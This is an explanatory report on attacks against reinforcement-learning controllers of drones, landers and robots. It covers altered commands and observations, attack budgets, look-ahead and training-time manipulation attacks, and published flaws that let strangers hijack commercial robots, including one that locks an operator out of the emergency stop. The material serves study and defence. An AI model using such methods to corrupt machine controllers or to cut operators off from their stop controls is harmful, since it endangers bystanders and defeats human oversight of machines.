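# Reinforcement learning in control of machines: the harm from altered commands, the safeguards, and the publication of attacks

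## How a learned controller drives a machine, and where it can be attacked

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher later. Engineers use RL to make controllers, the programs that turn sensor readings into instructions for motors, valves, heaters and flight surfaces. An RL controller and its machine form a cyber-physical system, in which software senses and acts on physical equipment, so a wrong number in the software can cause a collision or injure a bystander.

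Such controllers already outperform people at some fast tasks. In April 2025 a drone beat three human world-champion pilots in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi, on a track where it reached up to 100 km/h. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the neural network that flew it. The network has three layers of 64 neurons each and is small enough to run on the drone's own flight controller, where it computes new motor commands 500 times a second. It learned how to bank into a turn from a score, without rules written by a person. The process is easier to follow in a simpler task, in which a quadcopter (a drone with four propellers) flies to a waypoint, a chosen point in the air.

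### Learning to fly to a waypoint

RL divides the flight into short time steps. The drone's state at step $t$, $s_t$, consists of its position, velocity, tilt, rate of rotation and propeller speeds. The policy $\pi$ is a function that turns what the controller observes of that state into an action $a_t$, which for a machine is a command made up of a few numbers, such as four motor settings. The drone then moves to its next state, $s_{t+1} = E(s_t, a_t)$, where $E$ represents the physics, and the designers' formula gives a reward $r_t$ for the step.

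Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, give all these ingredients for a real racing drone whose waypoints are the centres of square gates. The command is four numbers between 0 and 1, one per motor. The reward for a step is

$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t - 0.001\,\lVert\Omega\rVert$$

where $d_t$ is the distance in metres to the next gate and $\Omega$ is the drone's rate of rotation. If the drone collides with something, the reward is −10 instead and the flight ends. So a metre of progress earns one point, spinning costs a little, and a crash costs as much as ten metres of progress.

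Training maximises the discounted return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, in which the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ferede and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999 at 100 steps per second. A reward one second ahead therefore keeps about 90% of its value, and a reward twelve seconds ahead, at the end of a training flight, keeps about 30%. That makes it worthwhile to give up a little speed now for a better line through the next gate. The training algorithm tries commands, compares the returns that follow, and adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to favour the commands that did better. The objective doesn't account for an attacker, so any resistance a policy has to tampering comes from the conditions it happened to meet in training or from the equipment around it.

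Such practice usually takes place in simulation, where a crash damages nothing. Ferede and colleagues trained on 100 simulated drones in parallel for a total of 100 million time steps, or roughly eleven and a half days of flying. Moving the policy to hardware is difficult because no simulator models the motors and drag exactly. One remedy is domain randomization, which varies the simulated drone's physical properties at random so that the policy cannot depend on any exact value. On the smaller of their two drones, a policy trained without randomization passed 46 gates in a twelve-second simulated flight but only 5 to 7 in real ones. A policy trained with each property varied by up to 10% passed 38 or 39 in real flights. Each policy made only three flights, but the gap is too wide to put down to luck. Randomization beyond 10% made the drone slower.

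### Once round the control loop

*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes the control loop in which a policy flies a quadcopter from waypoint to waypoint. The loop begins with sensors, such as a GPS receiver and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation. Their readings are noisy and partial, so an estimator merges them into a state estimate $s_t$. The policy takes this estimate and the current waypoint $g_t$ and computes the command $a_t = \pi(s_t, g_t)$. In this design the command has four parts: pitch for movement forwards and backwards, roll for sideways movement, thrust for climb and descent, and a gain that scales the overall speed. The motors, which are the drone's actuators, turn the command into physical force. The drone moves, the sensors measure the change, and the loop repeats.

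Designs differ in what lies between the policy and the motors. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), the policy outputs a thrust and a set of turn rates 50 times a second, and a conventional low-level controller, running ten times as fast, converts them into motor commands. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) also uses two layers, with off-the-shelf flight-control software as the low-level controller and a simulated delay of 40 milliseconds on each command. In *CrazyMARL* (2025), the policy's output goes straight to the motors 250 times a second. For the real flight in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy ran on a computer on the ground and sent commands to the drone by radio 100 times a second, an arrangement the researchers chose for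 safety.

What an attacker has to reach depends on these details. A command may be a value held in the drone's memory for a few milliseconds or a radio message sent across a room. A conventional low-level controller offers little protection by itself, because it is designed to achieve the turn rate it receives, whatever the source.

### What an attacker could change

Every link in the loop gives an attacker something to change, and so does the training that came before it. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted attacks by whether they hit the state, the action, the model or the reward. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, work from a similar list that also includes the environment. Applied to the quadcopter, it looks like this:

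| Point of attack | What the attacker changes | Effect on the quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Physical surroundings | Signals or objects that the sensors pick up, such as a counterfeit GPS signal | The sensors work properly and still give a false picture |
| Observations | Sensor data or the state estimate, inside the software | The policy receives a false position and steers away from the waypoint |
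| Rewards and training data | The scores or recorded flights behind the training | The policy learns bad behaviour before it ever flies |
| Policy weights | The numbers inside the network | Correct observations lead to wrong commands |
| Commands | The policy's output on its way to the motors | A correct command leaves the policy and a different one reaches the motors |

The difference between attacking a machine's surroundings and attacking its observations is clearest for cameras. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, distinguishes digital attacks, which alter pixel values, from physical attacks, which alter objects in the camera's view, such as road signs.

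The timing of an attack also matters, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the stage of the system's life cycle. A finished policy normally makes no further use of its reward, so an attacker who wants to corrupt rewards has to do so during training. Wu and colleagues describe such an attack on programs learning to play Atari video games, in which delaying rewards at random, or omitting some of them, reduced play to near-random levels. Attacks on observations or commands take place while the machine runs.

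Commands can also be easier to alter than weights. Salehi and Pattabiraman point out that the weights stay fixed after training, so a manufacturer can keep them in read-only memory, whereas the controller recomputes its commands at every step and must hold them in writable memory. They assume that the weights are in fact stored in read-only memory. If a drone accepts software updates, somebody could replace its weights through an update.

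### Altered commands and altered observations

An action-space attack deliberately changes commands after the policy has produced them and before the actuators carry them out. The policy outputs $a_t$, but the actuators receive $a_t + \delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the attacker's addition. An observation attack instead changes the policy's input, for example from $s_t$ to $s_t + \delta_t$, so that the policy itself computes a bad command, which the actuators carry out unaltered.

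Researchers have studied observation attacks far more, and the effects can be severe. *BadWAM* (2026) describes an attack on a type of robot controller that predicts how a scene will develop and chooses actions. The attacker can change the camera image only slightly, and searches for the change that moves the resulting commands furthest from the normal ones. For one version of the controller, the attack reduced the task success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%.

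Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) argue in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that steering a machine should be harder by altering its commands than by falsifying its observations. If an attacker adds a push to the left, a well-trained policy still receives the true position at the next step and commands a correction to the right, which may cancel the push. A policy with false observations can't make this correction because the error doesn't appear in its input.

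This argument works best for a brief disturbance. Suppose the attacker adds five degrees to the roll command at every step. The correction passes through the same corrupted channel, so the policy has to command five degrees the other way just to fly level, a situation it may never have met in training. If the addition is larger than the largest command the policy can give, the policy cannot fully correct for it. In Salehi and Pattabiraman's simulations, attacks on the roll command alone caused an RL controller without special protection to crash in 80% of missions. They also stress that the attack is hard to see from inside the software, because the policy's inputs are genuine and its outputs look sensible. A check on the inputs finds nothing wrong, and the effect appears only in the drone's motion.

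### Describing the attacker

An attack result means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could do. Control engineers studied attacks on actuators before RL researchers did. In the control literature, *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) describes attackers by what they know about the system, what data they can read and which signals they can alter. The RL literature makes much the same distinctions in different terms.

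The attack budget is the limit on how far an attacker may change commands. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) write the limit for a single step as $\lVert\delta_t\rVert_p \le b$, where $\delta_t$ is the change at step $t$ and $p$ sets how its size is measured. If an attacker adds 0.1 to each of four motor commands, the size of the change is 0.1 counting only the largest addition ($p=\infty$), 0.2 by straight-line distance ($p=2$), and 0.4 by adding the changes up ($p=1$). The same budget can therefore allow rather different attacks in two papers that measure size differently. A budget can also cap the total change over a window of several steps, written $B$, which lets the attacker hold back and use most of it at the most damaging moment. Physically, the limit may represent the energy needed to influence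 an actuator, or how noticeable the attack is.

An attacker knows the policy's internal weights in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack. The 2019 attacks are white-box and require the trained network, access to the stream of commands, and a copy of the training environment in which to simulate what comes next. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) observes that control engineers also often assume an attacker has full knowledge. This assumption is best read as a worst case. The 2020 attack by Lee and colleagues is black-box, but using it against a real machine would still require a good deal of access. Their attacker has a working copy of the policy and its environment, or a substitute for them, can read the controller's inputs or outputs, and can modify the outputs.

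Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack tries to lower the return through any kind of failure, while a targeted attack steers the machine to an outcome the attacker has chosen, such as a landing in the wrong place. Knowing the policy's weights is of limited help in a targeted attack, because they encode which commands serve the policy's own goal, not which would serve the attacker's. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a second policy with RL. Its actions are the additions $\delta_t$, and its reward rises as the victim gets closer to the attacker's goal.

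### Accident, manipulation and misuse

A crashed drone looks much the same whatever caused the crash, and people often confuse three causes. One is accidental failure of the controller. Bahnam and colleagues report that errors in the camera-based state estimate occasionally crashed their racing drone, and that their simulator did not model those errors accurately. Even their most reliable policy succeeded in only 88.4% of 43 flights, though they attribute most of the mishaps to development work or hardware.

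A controller's good record against accidental disturbances is weak evidence that it can withstand deliberate manipulation by an outsider. The *CrazyMARL* policy held its position to within about 8 cm in a wind averaging 3.5 metres a second, compared with 6 cm in still air. This suggests that it copes well with wind, but an attacker can look for the command and the moment at which a small change does the most damage.

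The remaining cause of harm is deliberate misuse by the machine's own operator, where the controller works as intended and the operator intends the harm. *Agile Interception* trained a policy to chase and catch another drone, and tested it in an indoor arena against a simulated target. Someone could use that skill to protect an airport or to bring down aircraft that are allowed to fly. Safeguards against outsiders do little to prevent such misuse, since the operator can switch them off, and a device that restores the policy's original commands would restore harmful ones too. The rest of this report is mainly about outside manipulation, with a brief return to operator misuse in the ranking of deployments.

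Anyone who approves an RL controller for a real machine, or decides how to handle a newly discovered attack on one, faces three questions. Which deployments could do the most harm if somebody altered their commands? Which safeguards work against which attackers, and how much do they reduce nominal performance, meaning how well the machine does its task when nobody is attacking it? When should researchers publish attack methods, and in how much detail?

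## How much damage a small change to the commands can do

Defenders can use published attacks to measure the harm a deployment could do, which they must know before they can compare deployments. Running an attack against a simulated copy of a machine is a stress test. It estimates how large a change to the commands the controller can tolerate, and often suggests which motor or valve needs protecting first.

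### Early tests on pumps and water tanks

Early tests of this kind came from control engineering. In 2008 Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry proposed a mathematical framework for analysing attacks on control systems in *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems*. In 2012 *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* reported attacks on real equipment, a rig with four water tanks, two pumps and two sensors. A remote computer controlled the pumps over a wireless network. It also ran a detector that raised an alarm if the gap between the sensor readings and a model's predictions passed a threshold.

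In one experiment the attacker altered only the commands to the two pumps. The attacker used an exact model of the rig to find a pattern of pumping whose effects cancel out at the sensors while they grow elsewhere. One tank ran dry about 25 seconds after the attack began. The detector's gap had risen only slightly by then. It crossed the threshold shortly afterwards, when a pump reached its limit and the effects stopped cancelling out. Oversized pumps would make such an attack worse, because the attacker could continue for longer before reaching that limit. Not every plant is vulnerable in this way, and on this rig the vulnerability depends on how the water divides between the tanks.

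In a second experiment, the attacker needed less knowledge, only how the system settles under a constant change. The attacker gradually introduced a constant error into one pump's commands and one sensor's readings. A tank overflowed after about two and a half minutes, and the alarm never went off.

Both attacks rely on linear equations that describe the plant and its controller. A neural network is not linear, so there is no comparable formula for the worst change to its commands, and RL researchers search for harmful changes instead.

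### One step at a time, or several steps ahead

In their 2019 paper, Lee and colleagues set out two versions of that search. The simpler one treats each time step separately. The attacker picks the change $\delta_t$ that leaves the policy with the lowest total reward, within the per-step budget $b$:

$$\min_{\delta_t}\; \left(r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta_t\rVert \le b$$

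Here $r_t$ is the reward that follows the altered command $a_t+\delta_t$. The later rewards, up to the last step $T$, are those the policy would earn if the attacker made no further changes. At the next step the attacker solves the same problem again with an allowance of $b$, and any unused allowance does not carry over.

In the look-ahead version, the attacker plans the changes for a window of $H$ steps together and shares one budget $B$ among them. In its simplest form the problem is

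$$\min_{\delta_t,\dots,\delta_{t+H-1}}\; \left(r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta_t\rVert + \dots + \lVert\delta_{t+H-1}\rVert \le B$$

The first $H$ of these rewards now follow altered commands. To solve the problem, the attack runs a copy of the policy and its environment forward through the window and divides the budget among the steps. It then makes only the first planned change and plans again from the new state with the remaining budget. Neither version uses the true reward. Lee and colleagues used the policy's probability for each command as a stand-in, because a trained policy gives high probability to commands that earned high rewards in training. This is one reason the attacks need the network's weights.

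Sharing a budget helps because a machine is more fragile at some moments than at others. A drone can wobble harmlessly in open air and crash from the same wobble beside a gate. Suppose that the harm from a change is its size multiplied by a weight for the moment at which it occurs, and that the harms simply add up. The attacker has a total budget of 5 to use over five steps:

| Step | Harm per unit of change | Even spread | All on one step | At most 2 per step |
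|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total harm** | | **2.0** | **5.0** | **3.2** |

Spreading the change evenly across the steps does 2.0 units of harm, and putting all of it on the fourth step does 5.0. The second figure is an upper limit that real equipment may not allow, because the actuator's range caps the change at each step. A motor already at full power, for example, cannot give more, whatever the command. With a cap of 2, the attacker can do at most 3.2 units of harm, and with a cap of 1, planning gives no advantage.

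The example also leaves out recovery. In the paper's appendix, Lee and colleagues found that look-ahead attacks generally did more harm when they spread their budget more continuously than when they saved it for a few strong interventions. A lander whose vertical thrusters cut out briefly could fire them again in time to avoid a free fall, but under steady interference it never got back to normal flight. Depending on the machine, good timing may therefore mean one strong push at a critical moment or a series of weaker ones that leaves no time to recover.

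Timing matters even to an attacker who cannot choose the new command. Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014), in *Vulnerabilities of cyber-physical systems to stale data*, considered an attacker who can read a controller's output in real time but can only block it, so that the equipment keeps working from old data. The damage then depends on the last value the equipment received before the block. An attacker can also use RL to learn the timing. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), a learned attacker that jammed a simulated quadrotor outperformed one that jammed at regular intervals, even when the learned attacker's estimates of the drone's state were noisy or lacked speed information.

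### Results from simulated landers and walkers

Lee and colleagues tried both of their attacks on Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a policy lands a spacecraft using one command for up-down thrust and another for left-right. They tested total budgets $B$ of 3, 4 and 5 with windows $H$ of 5 and 10 steps, and ran ten episodes for each combination. The step-by-step attack had a budget of $b = B/H$ at every step, so both attacks could make the same total change. A third attack made random changes of the same permitted size.

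At the lowest budget, with a five-step window, only the look-ahead attack lowered the lander's reward. At $B=5$, the step-by-step attack had a clear effect and the look-ahead attack had a severe one. Ten-step windows generally did less harm than five-step ones, because the same budget had to cover twice as many steps. Planning ahead also helped less as budgets grew, because both attacks were approaching the most damage they could do. Ten episodes is a small sample, but the pattern recurred in the other simulated machines the researchers tried. A defender who tests a controller against only the step-by-step attack could easily approve one that a better-planned attack with the same budget would defeat.

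These changes are not tiny. Lunar Lander accepts commands between −1 and 1, so a budget of 3 over five steps allows an average change of 0.6 per step, or 30% of the full range. The same budget over ten steps allows an average of 15%. Neither percentage converts directly to newtons or degrees on another machine.

Reward is also a poor measure of physical harm. In one episode the lander touched down, and the attack then lifted it off again and kept it hovering until time ran out. It lost a lot of reward by burning fuel, but it didn't crash. When the researchers attacked a lander trained with a different algorithm, it crashed at once, which ended the episode before it could lose much more reward. A long hover can therefore score worse than a crash. In a real deployment, impact speed or distance from the safe path would be a better measure of harm.

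The attacks showed which commands were most exposed. In nearly every episode, the look-ahead attack used more of its budget on up-down thrust than on left-right. In the episode that Lee and colleagues examined most closely, it stopped altering the left-right command after about 270 steps. On a simulated two-legged walker, more of the attack went to the left hip than to any other joint in most episodes. A defender could use such results to decide which actuator to check independently.

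Some machines are also more vulnerable than others. In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) multiplied the torque at each joint by a fixed factor throughout a simulated walk, and searched for the most damaging set of factors. The search required repeated simulations but not the policy's weights, and was limited to about 21 hours for a four-legged robot and 37 for a humanoid. Changes of up to 30% significantly reduced the four-legged robot's reward. At 50%, the most damaging attack mainly altered the hip and ankle of the leg the robot relied on most, and the robot tended to fall. The humanoid's results hardly changed, even at 50%.

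Otomo and colleagues suggest either that the humanoid fell so often in training that it learned how not to fall, or that torque changes affect its walk less because fewer feet touch the ground. The result covers only constant changes, so it is weak evidence of how the humanoid would cope with a change that varies from step to step. When a search finds no harmful change, the machine may still be vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

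### Steering a machine to a chosen place

An attacker may want to do more than make a machine perform badly. The 2020 paper by Lee and colleagues tested the targeted attack in which a second policy, the adversary, learns what to add to the victim's commands. The tests used two simulated robots that had to drive to a goal. The robot in Point-Goal is simple and can turn and move forwards and backwards. The robot in Car-Goal has two independently driven wheels, which make it harder for both the adversary and the robot's own policy to steer.

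The adversary received a reward when the robot approached the attacker's goal and a penalty when the robot reached its intended goal. One type of adversary received only the victim's commands and the distance to the attacker's goal. The other also received the victim's observations, such as position and speed. For each combination, the researchers trained five victims and five adversaries from different random starting points, or seeds, and ran ten episodes of 1,000 steps with each victim-adversary pair. Whenever the robot reached either goal, the simulator generated a new pair of goals.

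The averages below are for goals at least 0.5 units apart. Greater distances gave similar results.

| Robot | Information given to the adversary | Attacker's goals reached per episode | Robot's own goals reached per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | Commands and distance | 11.1 ± 4.5 | 0.8 ± 1.1 |
| Point-Goal | Observations as well | 6.2 ± 5.3 | 2.7 ± 2.9 |
| Car-Goal | Commands and distance | 5.5 ± 5.5 | 4.7 ± 4.4 |
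| Car-Goal | Observations as well | 1.5 ± 1.9 | 3.6 ± 3.4 |

A group of policies that Lee and colleagues later retrained reached their own goals about 11 times per episode when nobody was attacking them, so the better Point-Goal adversary controlled the robot about as effectively as a normal policy would. In Car-Goal the robot reached the attacker's goals about as often as its own, which is a serious failure but far from full control.

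The adversary with less information did better, which is odd. Lee and colleagues suggest that the commands already contain enough information for an attack, and that the extra observations acted as noise in the adversary's training. That seems plausible, since a policy with more inputs can in principle learn to ignore the extra ones but may need longer than the five million steps it had. Protecting the sensor readings from eavesdroppers may therefore not stop a targeted attack. However, the attacker still needs the distance to the chosen goal, which on a real machine has to come from a source such as a camera or a tracking signal.

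The wide spreads in the table come mostly from differences between random seeds. In Point-Goal, four of the five adversaries with less information learned an effective attack, compared with two of the five with more. In Car-Goal, the counts were two and one, respectively. The average of 5.5 therefore mixes adversaries that worked well with ones that barely worked, and a defender learns very little from training a single adversary and seeing it fail.

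Some of the difference came from the victim policies. The researchers trained 15 more pairs in Car-Goal and found that policies which often gave commands at the extremes of the permitted range were harder to steer. This is probably because the attacker has to overcome a full-strength command before the robot starts to move the wrong way. Deliberately building controllers like this would wear out real equipment, because they constantly switch between extremes. Lee and colleagues also retrained some victims under attack, which cut the attacker's successes by about half.

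### Why a working controller resists

Most of a controller's resistance to altered commands comes from feedback. Suppose an attacker gives a vehicle a constant unwanted acceleration of 0.1 m/s², about a hundredth of the acceleration due to gravity. Without feedback to correct this, the vehicle moves $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 10^2 = 5$ metres in ten seconds and keeps speeding up.

Now add a controller that pushes back in proportion to the vehicle's distance $x$ from where it should be, with some damping to stop it from oscillating:

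$$\ddot{x} = d - kx - c\,\dot{x}$$

Here $d$ is the attacker's 0.1 m/s², $k$ is the position gain and $c$ is the damping. The vehicle comes to rest where the controller's push balances the attacker's, at $x = d/k$. With a gain of 1 per second squared, that is 0.1 metres. The same attack now produces a steady offset instead of a growing error, and a steady 5-metre offset would require a push 50 times as hard.

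A learned policy has no explicit gain, but near the waypoint, one that reliably returns there should behave much as if it had one. Further away, in states that were rare in training, its corrections may be wrong.

Feedback protects less well against an attack that changes over time. Suppose the damping is weak, at 0.2 per second, and the attacker's push varies smoothly between +0.1 and −0.1 m/s², repeating about every 6.3 seconds, the vehicle's natural period. The vehicle's swings grow until it moves half a metre to either side, five times the offset from a constant push of the same strength. An attacker who plans ahead can find this timing by predicting how the machine will respond over the next few seconds.

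Feedback also corrects only what the sensors measure. The water-tank controller was designed to remove even a steady offset in its measured levels, but a tank still ran dry because the attack barely changed those measurements. Feedback also needs working commands to make its corrections. In simulations by Salehi and Pattabiraman, an unprotected drone policy completed about 40% of its missions when the attacker altered one of its four commands, and none when the attacker altered all four.

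### Altered commands during training

An attacker who alters commands during training can make a policy learn a target behaviour that the attacker has chosen. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analyses such an attack. If the policy picks a command close to the target, the attacker does nothing. Otherwise, the attacker substitutes the command that leads to the worst outcome. The training algorithm has no record of the substitution, so it attributes the bad result to the command the policy chose and gradually comes to favour the target.

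The theory gives a limit on how many steps the attacker has to alter. It uses the training algorithm's regret, which is the total reward lost during learning compared with always following the best policy. For an attacker who knows the environment completely, the number of altered steps $N$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$N \le \frac{\text{Regret} + C\sqrt{\text{Regret}}}{\Delta}$$

where $C$ depends on the length of an episode and the level of confidence required. $\Delta$ is the smallest gap, over all situations, between the value of behaving near the target and the value of taking the worst possible command. A good training algorithm makes fewer and fewer mistakes, so its regret grows more slowly than the number of training steps. If regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, training for 100 times as long requires only about ten times as many substitutions, and the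 altered share of training falls by a factor of ten. Somewhat perversely, the better the algorithm learns, the cheaper it is to corrupt.

The formula also shows that the attack cannot teach a policy to behave as badly as possible in every situation. $\Delta$ must be greater than zero because the attacker needs something worse than the target to substitute.

Luo and colleagues prove a similar result for an attacker who doesn't know the environment or the training algorithm and must find the worst commands by trial. This attacker alters more steps, but the number still grows more slowly than the length of training. It must see every state, command and reward, and be able to replace any command. Unlike the budgets $b$ and $B$, the number of altered steps doesn't reflect the size of each change, which can be as large as the machine allows.

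The tests used three common training algorithms on simple simulated tasks, including a slider on a rail and a vehicle on a flat surface. The theory assumes that regret grows slowly, which nobody has generally proved for these algorithms. On the slider, the trained policies chose commands within the target range more than 98% of the time. On the vehicle, the TD3 algorithm also exceeded 98%, but the older DDPG reached 71% to 84%, and its score fell slightly with more training. The theory seems a fair guide to what is possible in simple tasks. How well the attack would work on a complicated robot is an open question.

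Once a policy corrupted in this way is in service, it can do damage without further action by an attacker. Its commands reach the motors unaltered, so comparing the policy's output with the motors' input will not detect the corruption. Because most training takes place in simulation, both the machine and the computer that runs the simulator need protection.

### Does an attacker with access need a clever method?

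The obvious objection to this research is that an attacker who can change a drone's commands could switch off its motors instead. Planning the best sequence of small changes may seem to have little practical use, since the hard part was gaining access.

The objection is right for an attacker who has full access and doesn't mind being noticed. The worst case then depends on physical facts such as the machine's weight, its top speed and how close people are to it, and a defender can estimate it without any of these algorithms.

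The usual reply is that many attackers have less freedom than that, and that the budget represents their limits. An attacker who can only block messages, or can reach only one valve out of ten, has to do as much damage as possible with little influence. One who wants to damage equipment over weeks, or to spoil a product without anyone finding out why, has to avoid setting off alarms. Control engineers have worked out parts of the trade-off between damage and stealth precisely. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) calculates how much an attacker can degrade a system's performance at a given level of stealth. *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (2020) identifies which linear systems a hidden attacker can destabilise, and sets an upper limit on the damage to the others. Designers can use the same analysis to find the sensors and actuators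 that matter most.

The water-tank experiments suggest that how much damage someone with access can do may depend a good deal on the method. Some attacks emptied or overflowed a tank. The researchers also blocked sensor messages at random, each with a 90% chance of being lost, but the water levels hardly changed because the rig was running steadily and old readings were nearly as good as new ones.

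For RL, though, the reply is weaker than it sounds, because a mathematical limit on the size of a change doesn't guarantee that the change will go unnoticed. A small change can stand out in a quiet signal, while a large one may be hard to see in a noisy signal. Lee and colleagues say in the 2019 paper that they did not focus on whether their attacks would be noticed, and they leave a proper measure of detectability to future work. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) acknowledges a related problem: its limit stays the same at every step, but an attacker's strength may vary in practice.

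A defender can make the budget more meaningful by tying it to a real alarm. Suppose the vehicle in the feedback example has an alarm that goes off when it strays more than half a metre. A constant push has to stay below 0.5 m/s² to avoid the alarm, so it can move the vehicle at most half a metre. Any constant push that stays hidden is therefore harmless if half a metre is harmless, but the alarm is set too wide if a person is standing 30 centimetres away. This reasoning fails when nobody measures the dangerous quantity, like the level in the tank that ran dry, or when the harm comes faster than anyone can respond to the alarm.

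### What simulation leaves out

The water tanks were real, but their controller was conventional. The studies of learned policies by Lee, Otomo, Luo and their colleagues all used simulation, which can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it would be on a real machine.

The look-ahead attack on Lunar Lander made almost perfect predictions because the attacker's copy of the simulator started from the same random seed as the victim's and repeated every earlier command to reach exactly the same state. An attacker with an imperfect model of a real machine, in real wind, would plan less accurately, and the gap between the two attacks would probably narrow. The victims also had no defences, and no operator was there to press a stop button.

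Simulators also tend to simplify how actuators carry out commands. Real actuators respond late and have hard limits. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) leaves delays and actuator limits out of its tests, and explains that including them would mean reformulating the method. *Keep on Going* (2025) points out that lag and wear already make the movements of real humanoid robots depart significantly from the policy's commands. These effects could weaken an attack or make it worse. A slow motor smooths out a brief, well-timed change, but it also delays the policy's correction, and a worn joint may leave less margin before the robot falls.

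Simulations usually leave out what happens after a failure. A simulated episode ends when the lander hits the ground, regardless of its speed or whether anyone would have been underneath. Comparisons within one simulator, such as which command is most exposed or which of two controllers falls first, are more likely to carry over to a real machine than any particular budget or score. Even these comparisons need checking on the hardware, at low speed and with people kept well away.

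## How attackers have reached machines in practice

Every attack in the previous section requires someone who can already alter a machine's commands, which is often a reasonable assumption for robots connected to a network. Researchers who examined robots on sale in 2026 repeatedly found that a stranger could take them over, usually because some part of the system never checked who was sending the commands. It is much harder to say how often anyone has done so with bad intent, because nearly all the public cases involving robots are researchers' tests on their own machines. Industrial equipment has a longer record of real sabotage.

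### Flaws in robots on sale

The G1 EDU is a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two independent ways to gain full control of the computer that runs its movement. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes one that starts from a nearby network and another from Bluetooth range. The Bluetooth route combined several weaknesses. The robot accepted setup messages from anyone in range, Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot, and the robot's own software contained programming errors. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, classifies the flaw it lists as missing authentication for a critical function, which means the software does something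 important without checking who asked for it.

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the same computer controls the robot's cameras and speakers, and that a hijacked G1 could pass the attack to another in range. Laflamme tested this spread on only two robots in one room. Unitree has since fixed its cloud service and released firmware that reportedly blocks the attack.

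An intruder who controls the movement computer has close to the access that published attacks on policies require. The intruder could in principle replace commands on their way to the joints. If the computer also holds the robot's walking policy, the intruder could copy the policy's weights and mount a white-box attack instead of a black-box one.

This was not the first way found into Unitree's robots. In September 2025, IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* described a Bluetooth flaw in two humanoid and two robot-dog models. An attack using the flaw could spread from robot to robot. At a 2025 event of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao described a flaw in the company's cloud service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. So many flaws were found in about a year that the latest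 repair doesn't assure a buyer that no others remain.

The Vision 60 is a rugged four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) lists three serious flaws in it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026) describes one of them, another case of missing authentication, which let anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras, steer it, manage sensors such as GPS and lidar, and trigger its emergency stop. Access to the sensors may also allow observation attacks. Another flaw allowed a modified app to join a live session without the operator noticing.

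The remaining flaw worries me less for what it lets an attacker do than for what it stops the operator doing.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to messages that have no cryptographic protection. An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. An operator who relied on the app's stop button would lose both the button and the steering. INCIBE reported no available fix.

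Robot vacuums can do little physical damage, but a flaw in Shark's vacuums exposed many of them to remote commands. Each vacuum identified itself to Amazon's cloud service with a digital certificate whose permissions were far too broad. Someone who extracted the certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region. A researcher known as tokay0 tested this on vacuums he owned and could steer them remotely, according to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution*. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, reports that tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region in 24 hours, and that about 674,000 devices responded to a probe of the command feature. He didn't take control of those devices. The maker fixed the flaw in the cloud in July 2026, so owners had nothing to install.

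Finding such a flaw may not take a specialist. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, describes a software engineer who wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum with a games controller. While working on this with an AI coding assistant, he gained access to thousands of other people's machines.

Equipment that can do more harm has had similar weaknesses. Vulners, a catalogue of security flaws, lists a May 2026 flaw in the software of Universal Robots' industrial arms. An attacker could use it to run code on the robot over a network without logging in. The Hacker News' *Critical CODESYS Flaw Lets Hackers Take Over Industrial Controllers Without a Password* (2026) reports a December flaw in widely used industrial control software. It affected 26 products, and fixes were available for 13.

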